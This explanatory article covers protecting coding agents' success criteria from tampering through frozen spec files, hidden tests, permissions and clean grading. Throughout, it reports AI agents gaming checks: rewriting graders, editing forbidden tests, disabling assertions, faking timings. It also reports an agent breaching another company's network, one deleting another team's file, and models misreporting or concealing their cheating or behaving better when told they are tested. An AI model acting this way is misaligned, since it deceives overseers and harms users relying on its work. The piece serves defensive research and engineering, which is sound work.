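# Keeping success criteria out of reach of the AI agent they judge: separate specifications, access limits and one-way ratchets

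## Why an agent should not control its own success criteria

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps with tools, such as editing files and running programs. The software around the model, which gives it tools, instructions, permissions and memory, is called its harness. Much of the work people give to agents is programming, where one program can check another. A test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with an expected value, and a collection of tests is a test suite. Each test expresses a criterion, which is a condition the work must meet to count as successful. Criteria can also be written in prose. A grader, which may be a script, another model or a person, applies the criteria and issues a verdict.

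The agent often works in the same folder as the tests, with permission to edit everything in it. That suits human developers, who often have good reasons to change tests. But an agent told to make the tests pass can edit them instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and a numerical reward strengthens the behavior that scored well. Engineers have several protections against reward hacking, all based on the idea that the party doing the work should not control the standard for judging it.

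### A paging bug

Suppose a web shop has 45 products and lists 20 to a page, so it needs three pages. The function that counts the pages divides 45 by 20, drops the remainder and returns 2, so customers never see the last five products. A test checks that the function returns 3 for these numbers, and it fails. The developer asks an agent to fix the bug and get the test suite passing.

The correct fix is to round up instead of down, but the agent can also make the suite pass by changing the expected value in the test file from 3 to 2. The shop then still hides five products, and the code is in a slightly worse state than before, because a developer who later corrects the rounding will break a passing test.

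The agent could get the same result in subtler ways. It could leave the test alone and add a line to the function that returns 3 whenever the inputs are 45 and 20, which would stop working once the shop stocked a 46th product. Or it could tamper with the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success. A developer who looks only at the verdict can't tell any of these from a real repair.

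### The score depends on the work and on the criterion

Write w for the work, c for the criterion, and S(w, c) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the work earns under that criterion. In the example, w is the paging function and c is the test. The developer wants a better w. An agent that can edit both files faces a different problem:

maximize S(w, c) over both w and c.

Suppose the agent can write a criterion, c_any, that accepts any work, so that S(w, c_any) = 1 for every w. It nearly always can, since a test that checks nothing always passes. The agent can then get the maximum score with any work, including code it never changed, so a perfect score carries no information about w.

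If the criterion is instead frozen at some c₀, meaning that the agent cannot change it while its work is being done and judged, the problem shrinks to this:

maximize S(w, c₀) over w.

The only way left to raise the score is to change the work.

This result is modest, because freezing c₀ does not make it correct. S(w, c₀) is only a proxy for q(w), the quality the developer cares about. The function with the special case for 45 and 20 scores a perfect 1 but is still broken. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that almost no nontrivial reward function is perfectly specified, and that more powerful optimization finds more of the flaws. If that is right, a fixed set of tests gives less assurance as models improve. Freezing is still useful because people can study the gap between a fixed c₀ and q and add tests to narrow it. If the agent controls c, it can widen the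 gap, including by deleting tests that people have added.

### A moving target hides whether the work improved

A second argument for freezing applies even to an agent that never cheats. Say an agent produces work w₁ on Monday and scores 0.6 under criterion c₁. By Friday it has produced w₂, has also revised the criterion to c₂, and scores 0.9. The gain splits into two parts:

S(w₂, c₂) − S(w₁, c₁) = [S(w₂, c₂) − S(w₁, c₂)] + [S(w₁, c₂) − S(w₁, c₁)].

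The first bracket compares the old and new work under the new criterion, so it measures improvement in the work. The second applies both criteria to Monday's work, so it measures how much easier or harder the test became. Someone who sees only 0.6 and 0.9 cannot separate the two. The gain of 0.3 might come entirely from better work or entirely from easier tests, or the work might have got worse while easier tests more than made up for the decline. Freezing the criterion makes c₁ and c₂ the same, so the second bracket is zero.

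A developer could recover the split afterwards by running Monday's work against Friday's tests, but only if someone kept Monday's work. The result would still depend on a criterion the agent helped choose.

The argument matters most for systems that improve their output over many cycles. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which writes its own checks for office tasks and uses them to revise an agent's output. The checks stay fixed during each round of work and can change only between rounds, so any gain within a round comes from "a better product, not a moved target". On a benchmark of 50 office tasks, the paper's measure of consistent success over three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0%. That gain came from the whole system, including its feedback to the agent and its selection among several candidate outputs, so the figure does not show how much fixing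 the checks contributed.

### Changing the criteria, reading them and influencing the verdict

"Access to the tests" covers three powers, and a developer who removes one of them may leave the others in place.

In the main example, the agent has the power to change the criteria, so it can choose c. Agents have done this on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, where they passed by modifying the tests. Developers can protect against this by fixing the criteria before work starts, ideally in a separate spec file, and denying the agent permission to edit them. Some requirements, such as the minimum share of the code that tests must exercise, apply to all later work rather than to one task. For these, developers can use a ratchet, a rule that lets anyone tighten the requirement but only a separate authority loosen it.

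An agent that can read the criteria can leave c unchanged and fit w to the particular cases in c, as with the line that returns 3 for 45 and 20. A hidden test, which the harness keeps from the agent until the grader judges the work, helps prevent this. Making the file read-only does not, because the agent can still read it. Agents can also find answers outside the project. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%, according to CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, a 2025 overview from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hiding all the criteria has a drawback, though, because the agent then has to guess what the developer wants.

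The power to influence the verdict is easier to overlook. The work may be bad and the criterion sound, so that S(w, c) is low, yet the developer still receives a verdict of "pass". This can happen because a grader usually has to run the agent's code to test it, and running code can alter the files, tools and reports around it. Hiding the tests does not prevent a forged report, because forging one does not require knowing the answers. The protection is to decide the verdict where neither the agent nor its code can reach.

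*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known attacks on coding benchmarks into six classes, as groundwork for SplitBench, a framework that separates running tests from judging results. Three of the classes correspond closely to the three powers: tampering with acceptance checks, disclosure of evaluation information, and forged observations, where an evaluator accepts a report of success without verifying it. The other three are leftovers from one test that affect the next, outputs that exploit the software parsing them, and misuse of network access. These seem mostly to be other ways of getting at the answers or the verdict. The categories can overlap. An agent that replaces the grading program has arguably changed the criterion and forged the verdict in one step, and a developer would need to prevent both.

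### Two documented cases

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the best-known example. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to solve a set of programming-contest problems. The model replaced the program that checked its solutions with one that always reported success, submitted trivial programs, and scored 100%. On another task, o3 had to write a fast numerical routine. In a single run, it read protected information by finding the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, which it then returned, and it influenced the verdict by tampering with the timing so that the routine appeared to take almost no time.

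The rate of reward hacking varied with the setting. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. Overall, it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but says that harder tasks or a different harness could also explain it. If the first explanation holds, the power to read the criteria makes the other two powers more dangerous. These rates come from an earlier version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released version. METR also thinks it may have missed a significant number of cases.

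Telling the model not to cheat, which leaves its permissions unchanged, did not work well either. METR tried several additions to the instructions of one task, running each 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and most runs still included a plan to hack the reward.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, describe a second case. The centre used an AI-based tool to search its old evaluation records for cheating, and people then confirmed the successful cases. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether agents can repair real past bugs in open-source software. In one task, duplicate entries were causing an assertion (a line that halts the program when a stated condition does not hold) to fail, and the bug report proposed removing them. OpenAI's o4-mini instead turned the assertion into a comment, which the computer ignores,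 and the tests passed.

The disabled assertion was in the program under repair, not in the test files. CAISI also saw models edit the test files, sometimes changing expected outputs as in the paging example, but this gained them nothing because the benchmark restores those files before grading. Restoring them could not bring back the assertion, because it was part of w, which the agent had to be free to edit. A criterion inside the work is therefore very hard to freeze, which is a good reason to keep criteria somewhere else.

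Successful cheating was rare. o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks or adding logic that served only the tests, and CAISI found no such passes by the other models it examined on that benchmark. Hamin and Edelman put the rate across all the benchmark's records at 0.2% or more. The corresponding figure was 4.8% on an internal benchmark where agents must exploit known security flaws, because agents could earn credit just by overwhelming the target server. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones, which suggests that the existing protections prevented some cheating.

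### How often current models do it

Those models are old by late-2026 standards, and the newest ones often do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI built the test after an incident in July 2026, when agents in its internal security evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while searching for material related to their tasks. In a later addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

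*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same test. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Both rates cover more than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

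Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their system card covers reward hacking during training and behaviour on impossible tasks, among other subjects (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In an outside test, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average over a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Nearly all of the cheating came from two environments. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

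The post calls its findings very tentative, and the added line may have worked partly because it made clear what the test was about. Still, if a model behaves this differently when told it is being tested, it could cheat more in ordinary use than in an evaluation it recognizes.

Even if the true rate of hacking is low, it can still be a problem when developers run many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently has a 0.8% chance of being a hack, the chance that at least one in 100 attempts is a hack is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Successful hacks tend to score very well, so picking the best attempt favours them. METR used the same tendency to find cheating on RE-Bench, starting with the runs that had suspiciously high scores.

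### The behaviour needs no intent to deceive

A model can do this without scheming. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, so if a model earned it by editing a test, it becomes more likely to edit tests. METR points to an older system that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. It had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the score. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

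An unclear criterion can produce the same behaviour. In a chess experiment described in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that the task measured "your ability" to beat leading chess programs. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. The second sample is small, and the result contrasts with METR's failure to change o3's behaviour with instructions. But at least some of what looks like cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague request.

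Agents sometimes cheat even when they can recognize that the user wouldn't want it, and their own accounts don't reliably reveal it. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to return the scorer's precomputed answer matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. peralice found that Fable 5.2 described some of its solutions with numbers that differed materially from those in its code. CyberScoop reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on security challenges, the models did not reliably report their cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

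A person relying on a verdict does not need to know the agent's motive. CAISI defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's intent was, because either way the score no longer measures what it should. The shop's customers cannot find the last five products whether the agent misunderstood the test or meant to fool the developer. In either case, an agent without permission to edit the test cannot change the 3 to a 2.

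## Writing the criteria in a separate file before work begins

Before denying an agent permission to edit the criteria, a developer must put them in a file the agent doesn't need to change. In practice this means sorting a project into four parts: the work, the criteria, a statement of intent and a record of progress. The statement of intent describes what the user wants, often in a sentence or two, and the record of progress covers what the agent has tried and finished.

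The agent needs write access to the work, and it usually keeps the progress record too. The statement of intent belongs to the user. Responsibility for writing the criteria is harder to assign. A person can write them, but that is slow for a project with hundreds of features, so developers often have an agent draft them. If they do, the draft should be complete and frozen before the work starts.

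### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too long for one session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and an agent starts each new session with no memory of the last one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, given only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (its chat site), tried to build everything at once and filled its context window halfway through. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the site existed, and declare the job done.

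The second failure comes from missing criteria, because a session without a list of what the site should do can only judge by appearances. Anthropic's harness supplies the list in the first session and uses it in every later one:

1. An "initializer agent" expands the user's request into a file of required features, more than 200 for the chat site. Each entry has a description, steps for checking it, and a field called "passes", which the agent sets to false. One entry requires the New Chat button to create a fresh conversation, and its steps include clicking the button and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar.
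2. The same agent writes a start-up script and a progress file, and saves everything in Git, a system that records each change to a project.
3. In each later session, a "coding agent" reads the progress file, the Git history and the feature list, and picks the most important unfinished feature.
4. It starts the site and checks that the basic functions still work, so that it doesn't build on something broken.
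5. It builds the one feature and tries it in a browser, as a user would. If the feature works, it changes "passes" to true, saves the code and writes a summary for the next session.

The coding agent's prompt strictly forbids it from changing anything in the feature list except the "passes" field. Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, still recommends telling Claude that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The agent could disobey the prompt, since it has write access to the whole file.

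The list is in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. Anthropic also tried Markdown, which is lightly formatted prose, and found that the model was more likely to change or overwrite it inappropriately. The company didn't report how often this happened or explain why. One plausible reason is that a model can update a JSON field by replacing a single value, without rewording the text around it. JSON also allows a short script to compare the file with the original and confirm that only "passes" values differ. But AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, points out that the format offers no protection by itself. Anthropic recommends free text for progress notes, where rewording does little harm.

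The design's weak point is that the coding agent decides for itself when a feature passes. Claude tended to mark features complete without testing them properly. It would run small tests or send requests to the server but miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Telling it to test in a browser helped a great deal, but it couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. A "true" in that field is therefore the agent's own report on its work, and a developer should treat it as a record of progress rather than proof that the feature works.

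### Agreeing on the criteria before each stage

In March 2026 Anthropic described a second harness, built by Prithvi Rajasekaran, in which a separate agent does the grading. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product description. A generator builds the product in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and grades each sprint.

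The planner leaves out technical detail because an early mistake would affect everything built on it. The November design had this problem. According to AI Engineer, one of the speakers said at the talk that a list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. But a high-level description is too vague to test against, so the agents settle the criteria one sprint at a time. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator objects to weak tests, missing cases or excessive scope. They exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract", and the generator writes code only after that. Each of the evaluator's grading criteria has a hard threshold, and a sprint fails if it falls below any of them.

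Rajasekaran asked the harness to build a program for making retro video games. The planner planned 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The resulting game was playable. A single agent given the same request produced an application that looked reasonable, but its game ignored the player's input. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contracts.

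An agreed contract did not guarantee strict grading. In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments he disagreed with and rewriting its prompt. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

The wording of the criteria can also affect the work before anyone grades it. In related experiments on web design, Rajasekaran gave the same four criteria to the generator and the evaluator. Phrases such as "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. But even the first attempts, before any feedback, were better than designs made without the criteria.

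When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, because the new model could work coherently for more than two hours without them, and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. In a music program, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the planner's description called for it. A better model may need fewer intermediate contracts, but the evaluator still needed a written description of what the product should do.

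### Autoresearch and its three files

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, used a simpler division for machine-learning experiments. An agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improved. It can run about 100 experiments overnight. Three files matter:

- `train.py` holds the model and the training procedure. It is the only file the agent edits.
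- `prepare.py` holds the fixed settings, the data preparation and the evaluation. The instruction for this file is "do not modify".
- `program.md` holds the agent's instructions. The human edits it.

The score measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text kept out of its training. Karpathy chose a measure that does not depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can't get a better number just by splitting the text differently. The fixed training time stops the agent from improving the score by training the model for longer.

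Karpathy also tells users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, which most likely means turning off the prompts that ask for approval before each action. If so, the layout makes clear which file the agent should leave alone but does not stop the agent from editing it. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which applies the same layout to setting transmission power in mobile networks, adds a check that detects edits to the evaluation file but does not prevent them. At every iteration, the system computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.

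An agent in such a loop makes hundreds of consecutive decisions with no human watching, as *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so it has many chances to find flaws in the frozen score.

The three designs assign the parts as follows, with the writer of each in brackets.

| Part | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Request (user) | Request (user), expanded into a product description (planner) | `program.md` (human) |
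| Criteria | Feature list (initializer agent) | Sprint contract (generator and evaluator) | `prepare.py` (human) |
| Record of progress | "Passes" field, notes, Git history (coding agents) | Git history (generator), bug reports (evaluator) | Log of experiments (agent) |
| Work | Site code (coding agents) | Application code (generator) | `train.py` (agent) |

### An example spec file

A spec file for the web shop with the paging bug could follow the layout of Anthropic's feature list. Here the developer has added requirements beyond the original repair. The top line marks the only field the agent may write.

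```json
{
  "agent_may_write": ["passes"],
  "criteria": [
    { "id": "P1",
      "criterion": "A partly filled last page counts as a page",
      "check": "45 products, 20 per page: 3 pages",
      "passes": false },
    { "id": "P2",
      "criterion": "No empty page follows a full last page",
      "check": "40 products, 20 per page: 2 pages",
      "passes": false },
    { "id": "P3",
      "criterion": "The shop owner can change the page size",
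      "check": "45 products, 10 per page: 5 pages",
      "passes": false },
    { "id": "P4",
      "criterion": "An empty shop has one page, for a notice",
      "check": "0 products, 20 per page: 1 page",
      "passes": false },
    { "id": "P5",
      "criterion": "Customers see all products except withdrawn ones",
      "check": "45 products, 1 withdrawn: the other 44 appear once each",
      "passes": false }
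  ]
}
```

"False" here means nobody has yet shown that the criterion holds. The old code already gives the right answer for P2, but its entry starts at false like the others.

Keeping "passes" in the same file as the criteria is convenient, but the agent then needs permission to write to that file. Ordinary file permissions cover whole files, so an agent that can update "passes" can also change the criteria. To make the criteria read-only, a developer can move the "passes" values to a second file that refers to P1 to P5 by name.

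### When an agent drafts the criteria

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "list all the shop's products, 20 to a page", meaning only the products on sale. The agent thinks this includes withdrawn products. It writes code that lists them and a test that checks for them, so the test passes without any cheating. Freezing the test before coding would not have helped, because the agent misunderstood the request before it wrote either the test or the code.

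Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that an agent's own tests are weak evidence, partly because code and tests based on the same reading of the requirements can agree with each other and both be wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent misreads 10% of requirements and writes its tests from the same reading. Its tests miss all of those errors. If a second author writes the tests and also misreads 10%, independently, both are wrong about only 1% of requirements, and some of those misreadings will differ, causing a test to fail.

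In practice the errors are not independent. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Two sessions of the same model also share their training, so the benefit of a second reader is probably smaller than calculated.

Their proposed remedy is a "Verification Contract", which an agent may draft but a person approves before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists specific claims that a test could disprove and the evidence needed to support them. In their example, users of a document service may read only the documents they own. The claims include that the service rejects expired logins and never returns a deleted document. The entry also lists as an open question whether an administrator may read everything, which a coding agent might otherwise guess. The contract's length depends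 on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person can still review it when the code is too long to read.

Sion and April tested the value of a separate verifier, but not the contract itself. They used three small services with ten requirements each, two of them written by outside models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A second session of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, wrote another set, first from the requirements alone and then with read access to the code. The researchers ran both sets against 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault.

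The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The faults on which they differed mostly involved subtle interactions. For example, one service gave each payment request a key so that a repeated request would not charge the customer twice. In one faulty version, the key was tied to the login session instead of the user, so the protection failed after a new login. In ten opportunities to catch this fault or a similar one, the verifier's tests succeeded six times and the builder's never did.

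This is good evidence that a second author thinks of cases the first one missed. We can learn little from it about shared misunderstandings, because the builder's final programs were correct in all 15 runs and only its tests were incomplete. The verifier used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens (the small units of text that models process), depending on the setup, so some of its advantage may come from extra effort rather than a fresh start. It had no advantage on one of the three services.

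Changing the model didn't help. A verifier running GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's own tests. The study tested only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. Still, a developer with a limited budget should probably try a fresh session before paying for a second provider.

Verifiers that wrote tests before seeing the code also raised at least one open question about the requirements in 91.1% of runs. The researchers had left some points vague on purpose, such as how the service should treat an empty payment key. The verifier that started from the requirements asked about that in most runs, while the builder and a verifier that saw the code from the start never did. A person can easily settle such a question before the criteria are frozen. But no verifier asked about administrators, the example in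 the researchers' own contract, so a person still has to look for questions the agents miss.

Criteria drafted by an agent can count as independent evidence only if that agent has not seen the builder's code, reasoning or tests. Otherwise, the criteria may just describe what the code does. Someone who knows what the user wants must also have approved the criteria, because a builder that follows a mistaken criterion will still pass it.

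Anthropic's November harness meets the first condition when it drafts the feature list, since no code exists yet, but it has no step for human approval. The coding agents build from this list, and Anthropic notes that they differ from the initializer only in their first prompt. If the initializer misreads the request, the coding agents can build the wrong site and correctly mark every feature as passing. The March harness does worse on the first condition because the builder proposes how to verify its own work. With either harness, a developer could fix much of the problem by reading the criteria before coding starts.

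### Testing the criteria before freezing them

Before freezing a criterion, the developer should both approve it and check that its test can fail, because a sensibly worded criterion can still have a useless test.

The simplest way to check a test is to run it on an empty solution, such as a function that returns nothing. If the test passes, it has not measured any work. Criteria that forbid something often have this fault. For example, "Withdrawn products never appear" is true of a shop that shows no products. P5 avoids the problem by requiring the other 44 products to appear.

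The next check is mutation testing. The developer makes small deliberate errors in a working program and runs the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. If every test passes on a mutant, the tests would also miss that error in real work. For the page count, the correct function divides the number of products by the page size, rounds up, and never returns less than 1. The table shows the results of applying P1 to P4 to this function, an empty function, the shop's original code and four mutants.

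| Version of the function | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: returns nothing | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Original bug: drops the remainder | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Rounds to the nearest whole number, halves upward | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Drops the remainder, then always adds 1 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Always uses 20 as the page size | pass | pass | fail | pass |
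| Returns 0 for an empty shop | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Each of the four mutants fails a different criterion and passes the other three. If the developer had frozen P1 alone, three of the mutants would have passed, including one that gives a shop with 40 products a blank third page. An agent that can read the file could still write special cases for all four criteria.

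Some mutants are harmless. For example, changing "if there are 0 products" to "if there are 0 or fewer" makes no difference in a shop that can't have a negative number of products. No test should fail on such mutants, so the developer has to exclude them before counting how many mutants the tests detect.

A high count is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the study by Sion and April, the builder's own tests detected a median of 95.2% of small automatic mutants, but only 85.1% of the deliberate faults, and 77.1% on the service with the payment keys. A few handwritten mutants that break the interaction between two requirements are worth adding.

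The last row of the table matters as much as the others, because a correct solution must also pass the criterion. Sion and April learned this when their own harness ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so the tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version. These tests made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. The fault was discovered when the builder refused to change its code to pass them. Tests that expected the wrong result were much rarer, at 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests.

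For a large application, no correct solution exists before the work begins. The developer can still run the criteria on an empty project, and can write throwaway versions of the riskiest parts to mutate. In Sion and April's design, the rest of the mutation testing happens later. The verifier freezes its first tests before seeing the code. Once the code exists, the verifier mutates it and adds tests for the mutants that survive, but it can't alter the frozen tests. The frozen tests caught most of the detected faults. Counting each fault once per run, they alone caught 27 cases, the later tests alone caught seven, and both caught 186.

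When the criterion is a numerical score, the equivalent check is to score a trivial solution and a good one. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, running every transmitter at full power scores 1.000, and an established algorithm scores 1.485. Recording both numbers before the agent starts makes it clear that a score of 1.02 barely improves on the trivial solution, and that a score far above 1.485 is a reason to inspect the work before believing it.

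## Preventing the agent from editing the tests

A spec file and the tests that check its criteria stay frozen only if something keeps the agent from changing them. Developers have six common ways to do this, listed here from weakest to strongest: tell the agent not to edit the tests, have the harness refuse the edit, make the files read-only, check a fingerprint of the files before each run, require a person to approve changes, or discard the agent's copies and grade with clean ones. Telling the agent ranks last because it works only if the agent obeys, and grading with clean copies ranks first because it works even if the agent has edited its own. The order in between is rough, because a tired reviewer can miss an edit that a short script would catch.

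### Telling the agent not to edit them

A written prohibition takes one sentence and can be used in any harness. It helps with agents that might edit tests only because nobody told them not to, and it makes violations easier to identify. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

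But nothing enforces the sentence. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes spending three weeks trying to make coding agents attach a "permit" to every change to a live-music chat app. The permit was a file stating the change's scope, its risk and the evidence that it worked. One agent read the rule, acknowledged it and submitted a change without a permit. Expanding the rule did not change what the next agents did, and Meiklejohn eventually counted nine occasions on which agents had skipped, broken or gone around the requirement. A 2026 post, *why do models task game*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code also sometimes override explicit instructions, such as an instruction to undo their work.

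### ImpossibleBench

The main source on how often agents break the rules to pass tests is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The instructions give the description priority over the tests and forbid editing them. A correct function fails, so an agent can pass only by violating its instructions, and the ideal score is 0%.

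The tasks are 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each solved by a single function, and 349 real bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has two impossible versions. The "one-off" version changes the expected value in one test. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no consistent program can pass both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the bug repairs, the researchers ran the altered tests on the known repair and on the unrepaired project, and dropped any task where either passed. The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed.

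Zhong and colleagues tested eight models released between February and August 2025. On the one-off bug repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. The models cheated far less on small problems, and GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The conflicting bug repairs allow a comparison with newer models, because Liang, Fisac and colleagues ran 348 of them in *The Memory Trap* (November 2026).

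| Model | Released | Rate on conflicting bug repairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 28–30% | Liang and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |

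The newer Claude models seem to cheat less, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies set different limits on how long agents could work. These models still cheat often, given that they were explicitly told not to. Across the five models that Liang and colleagues tested, agents edited the forbidden tests in 18% of runs.

On the contest problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The smallest model cheated least, so capability alone doesn't predict the rate. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematical research and office work as well as coding, also reports that frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

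These figures all come from tasks where the only honest result is a failing test, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

### How much the wording matters

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which included the same ban, in capital letters, on modifying tests. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. On the conflicting contest problems, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%.

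Those results are weak evidence about test editing, because the models in that experiment had no tools and could submit only the function itself. The prompt reduced cheating inside the code. On the bug repairs, where agents could edit the tests, moving from a looser prompt to the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. When Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to Sonnet 5.5's instructions, the number of one-off contest problems on which it cheated fell from 22 of 60 to one. Even "This session is recorded" reduced it to six. Neither sentence measurably reduced honest passes on the original problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports weaker results. On impossible coding problems, an instruction against hacking lowered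 that model's hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that required using a graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

So a prohibition is worth writing, and it can work very well on small, self-contained tasks. But a developer can't tell in advance whether it will work on a particular project, and METR's experience with o3 shows that it sometimes has almost no effect.

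### Permission rules and read-only files

A permission rule moves the prohibition from the prompt into the harness. When the agent tries to edit a file in the test folder, the harness blocks the edit and returns an error. This stops direct edits even when the agent has misread or forgotten its instructions. However, most coding agents have a command line as well as an editing tool, and a rule about the editing tool does not necessarily stop programs run from the command line from changing the tests.

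The rule also has to be switched on. Meiklejohn wrote a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point, to block any change without a permit. But someone had to install it separately in each copy of the project, and agents kept submitting changes without permits. An agent has little reason to install a check that doesn't help with its task, so the developer should build it into the environment.

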